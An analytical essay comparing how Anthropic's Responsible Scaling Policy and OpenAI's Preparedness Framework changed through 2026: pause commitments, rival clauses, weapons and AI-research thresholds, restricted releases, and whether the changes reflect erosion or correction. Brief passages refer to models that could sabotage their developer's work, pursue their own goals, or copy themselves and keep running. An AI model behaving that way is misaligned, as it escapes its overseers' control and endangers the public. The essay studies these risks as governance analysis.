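Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February 2026. The table compares the first version, the version in force when Opus 4 came out, and the version in force in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
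| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever its models get ahead of its safety measures | If it would be training a model as capable as one whose required security is not ready | Only in two situations that depend on its rivals; it may choose to stop in others |
| Planning for the next level | Define level 4 before training level 3 models | Review the thresholds at each upgrade | No fixed list of safeguards for future levels |
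| Help for novices with weapons | Any substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Automated AI research | A tentative idea for level 4 | Replacing an entry-level researcher | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Regular checks | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Risk reports every three to six months |

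The biggest change is in the first row. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version. It must now delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own precautions are worse than theirs. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

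Some thresholds have become stricter in one respect and looser in another. In February 2026, the higher biological threshold applied to a model that could significantly help a team of experts build a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has covered weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, which makes it stricter. But it now applies only if the model can replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, from design through release. This makes it looser, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing those specialists.

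Anthropic dropped its entry-level threshold for AI research at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out without subjective judgements (Anthropic 2026, log of changes).

Anthropic's new policy keeps part of the old threshold's purpose. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy calls for a similar argument about any widely used model that could plausibly sabotage the company's work, and this requirement may apply earlier. Other changes gave outsiders more influence. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

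### OpenAI's framework and the word "halt"

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December as a "living document". Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical with safeguards in place. It could release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

The 2025 version replaced the scores with two thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what those safeguards were. The firm stop remained, but how strict the safeguard requirements are depends on what OpenAI counts as "sufficiently". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety policies, thought the new framework was clearer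 than the old one, but he noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracked. It removed persuasion, which it now handles through other rules, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. At the same time, it gave AI self-improvement its own category.

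The promise to halt became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so any halt must have been fairly short. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have had to specify the missing safeguards by then or conclude that the model was below the threshold.

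Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the EU's rules. But the California law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason. The law can therefore stop a company from quietly ignoring a promise to pause, but not from openly removing it.

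### If a rival releases first

In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Both companies have since adopted clauses that let them take a rival's behaviour into account. The comparison in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows that Anthropic's first such clause dates from October 2024.

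| Policy | What has to happen first | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, publish its reasons |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Admit the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate |
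| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released such a model | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No particular release, but Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high | Compare itself with rivals and, if this matters greatly to the decision, get approval from its board and the Trust |

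Anthropic's trigger has become easier to meet with each version. OpenAI's clause is stricter than either of Anthropic's later ones because OpenAI must confirm that something has already happened. But if the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would be more protective than none, and only the condition about overall risk would prevent a large reduction in safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to OpenAI's clause.

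OpenAI may also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are enough.

Such clauses can let risk grow from one company to the next if each tolerates a small increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company releases a model without safeguards and creates a 4% chance of a catastrophe within a year. A second company is willing to add a tenth to the existing risk, so it releases a model with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 4.4%. A third company adds a tenth to that. Once five companies have each added a tenth, the chance is about 6.4%, although each of the five could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

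The companies are right to ask what difference their own release would make, just as the rule in the first section counts only the risk that A adds. But they would be wrong to ignore how their release affects other companies' decisions. In this example, the second company directly adds 0.4 percentage points. If the other four would have held back without its release, it has helped to add 2.4.

There is still a good argument for the clauses. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may sell the most advanced models and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research. The pause would deprive the world of the safer product and prevent very little harm. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as dangerous and widely available. It is much weaker when the rival's model is only a forecast, since the forecast may be wrong and the rival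 may be making the same forecast about the careful company.

Anthropic's current reasoning rests on a forecast of this kind. In both February and July 2026, it wrote that a situation where one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections had "not yet arisen", but was likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected competitors to behave badly, not in response to the rival release that was supposed to justify weaker commitments.

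The rules can also lead companies to improve their safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has found a much better safeguard, and could adopt it at no greater cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resembled those in Anthropic's updated policy, so it evidently knew the policy containing Anthropic's first rival clause when it published its own. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, but both companies faced the same competitors and could have reached it separately, much as several companies loosened their rules on military use within about a year.

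### Anthropic's announcement about AI research

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The next day, in documents for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The threshold is harder to reach than "doubling the pace of progress" may suggest. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

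The independent evaluator METR had reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details might help other developers speed up too.

The 2026 policy did not require Anthropic to stop work once it had met the threshold. Anthropic would have had to delay only in the two situations involving rivals, and it could hardly claim a clear lead with OpenAI close behind. Under the policy, meeting the threshold mainly led to more scrutiny. If Anthropic publishes a risk report so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version and publish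 an assessment. Anthropic also plans to record and analyse all critical activity in its AI development, and to fund ambitious security research.

The 2025 policy required, at minimum, security that could prevent a foreign government from stealing the weights of a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but commits itself only to working towards it. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so the announcement does not prove that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. But if it had, it would have needed that security in place, while the new policy allows it to go ahead without it.

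### Restricted models and withheld findings

Companies sometimes hold back valuable models, which they would not do if each release simply made the next one easier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first.

As early as 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to offer a dangerous model to a small group of vetted users, such as cancer researchers who needed biological knowledge that others could misuse. OpenAI's framework includes a similar option called "trust-based access".

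A company that restricts access to a model gives up sales, so a restriction is better evidence of caution than a promise is. But it can be a first step towards a wider release. Once a few dozen companies have used the model without an accident, its developer has customers who want more access, staff who know how to run it and a record that seems reassuring, although it covers only people the developer chose because it trusted them. GPT-2 went from selected researchers to everyone in nine months. A restriction is more likely to last if the developer says beforehand what evidence would justify ending it.

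Anthropic and OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint over cryptography in December 2026. Their models had helped find weaknesses in methods that protect data, and the companies had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

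Two close competitors publicly agreed to withhold a method of breaking codes, which is hard to explain if competition always weakens limits. But they gave up less than a company that withholds a model. They can still sell their models and continue the research, and publishing the method would have earned them little except prestige. By acting together, they also avoided the fear that a rival would gain from their restraint, which usually weakens such promises.

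### Erosion or correction

One explanation for the changes in the two policies is that competition weakened them. On this view, a company makes a strict promise while it is easy to keep, then loosens it when a model is about to make it hard to keep. The other explanation is that the first rules were guesses, made before anyone had much experience, and that some were too cautious or badly designed.

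If the erosion reading is right, we should expect companies to loosen rules shortly before those rules would stop them, and to tighten mostly rules that are easy to follow, such as reporting requirements. If the correction reading is right, we should expect companies to change rules in response to new evidence about the danger, tightening as well as loosening them, even when a stricter rule is burdensome.

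The timing of Anthropic's changes to its safety commitments suggests that they were eroding. On 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released its first model under level 3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for level 4 by the time it developed level 3 models. Eight days before that release, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a trusted employee with regular access to the weights. Anthropic removed the entry-level research threshold when it was struggling to show that a model was below that threshold.

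But correcting a flawed rule could produce the same pattern, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. Anthropic explained its change to the rule on insiders by arguing that the main danger from a level 3 model came from large numbers of people using it without filters, which was more likely if someone found a way round the filters than if an employee stole the weights. That argument is about risk, and it is reasonable regardless of when the change was made.

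Anthropic's review of its first year is similarly ambiguous. The company found that it had completed one set of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. But a three-day delay is trivial, and fewer, better tests may well catch more, as long as models do not improve too much between them.

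Anthropic's stated reasons are better evidence than the dates. In 2024, it stopped treating signs of autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) as an automatic trigger for level 3 safeguards. It explained that it no longer thought the abilities it had described were dangerous enough to need them. This is the kind of reason a company would give if it were correcting an earlier overestimate of the risk.

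Anthropic (2026) introduced its new policy as the result of more than two years of learning what worked. But in a statement to Business Insider, the company attributed dropping its promise to pause to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, it still recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protections than it is willing to promise on its own. It presumably would not recommend such protections if it had decided that the old safeguards were excessive. So the erosion reading fits the pause commitment best, while the correction reading fits several of the technical thresholds.

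A company can weaken its commitments under competition without being dishonest. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it will not follow. A false promise can do harm if legislators rely on it and decide they do not need a law. But admitting a company's constraints may also affect other companies. Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A company that was considering a promise to pause now has a respectable reason not to make one, even if it never uses a rival clause.

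Competition could also have caused both the releases and the weaker rules, without one leading to the other. The record gives some support to the narrower claim that releasing a model lets its developer reuse safeguards, gives rivals a new baseline and, if nothing goes wrong, makes the next warning easier to dismiss. None of these effects necessarily makes the next release unsafe, and nobody has measured how much any of them matters.

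If governments required all leading developers to pause under the same conditions, Anthropic's response could help to separate the two readings. If competition was the problem, Anthropic should support strict conditions, because it would no longer fall behind competitors by following them. If it had come to think pausing was unnecessary, it should argue for looser ones.

Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold in May 2026 and decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. For a simpler comparison, it could now also ask its external reviewers to judge the same model against the February wording. If the model crossed neither threshold, the rewrite made no difference to that release. If it crossed only the older one, Anthropic would have to explain what it had learned about biological weapons between February and May that justified the change.
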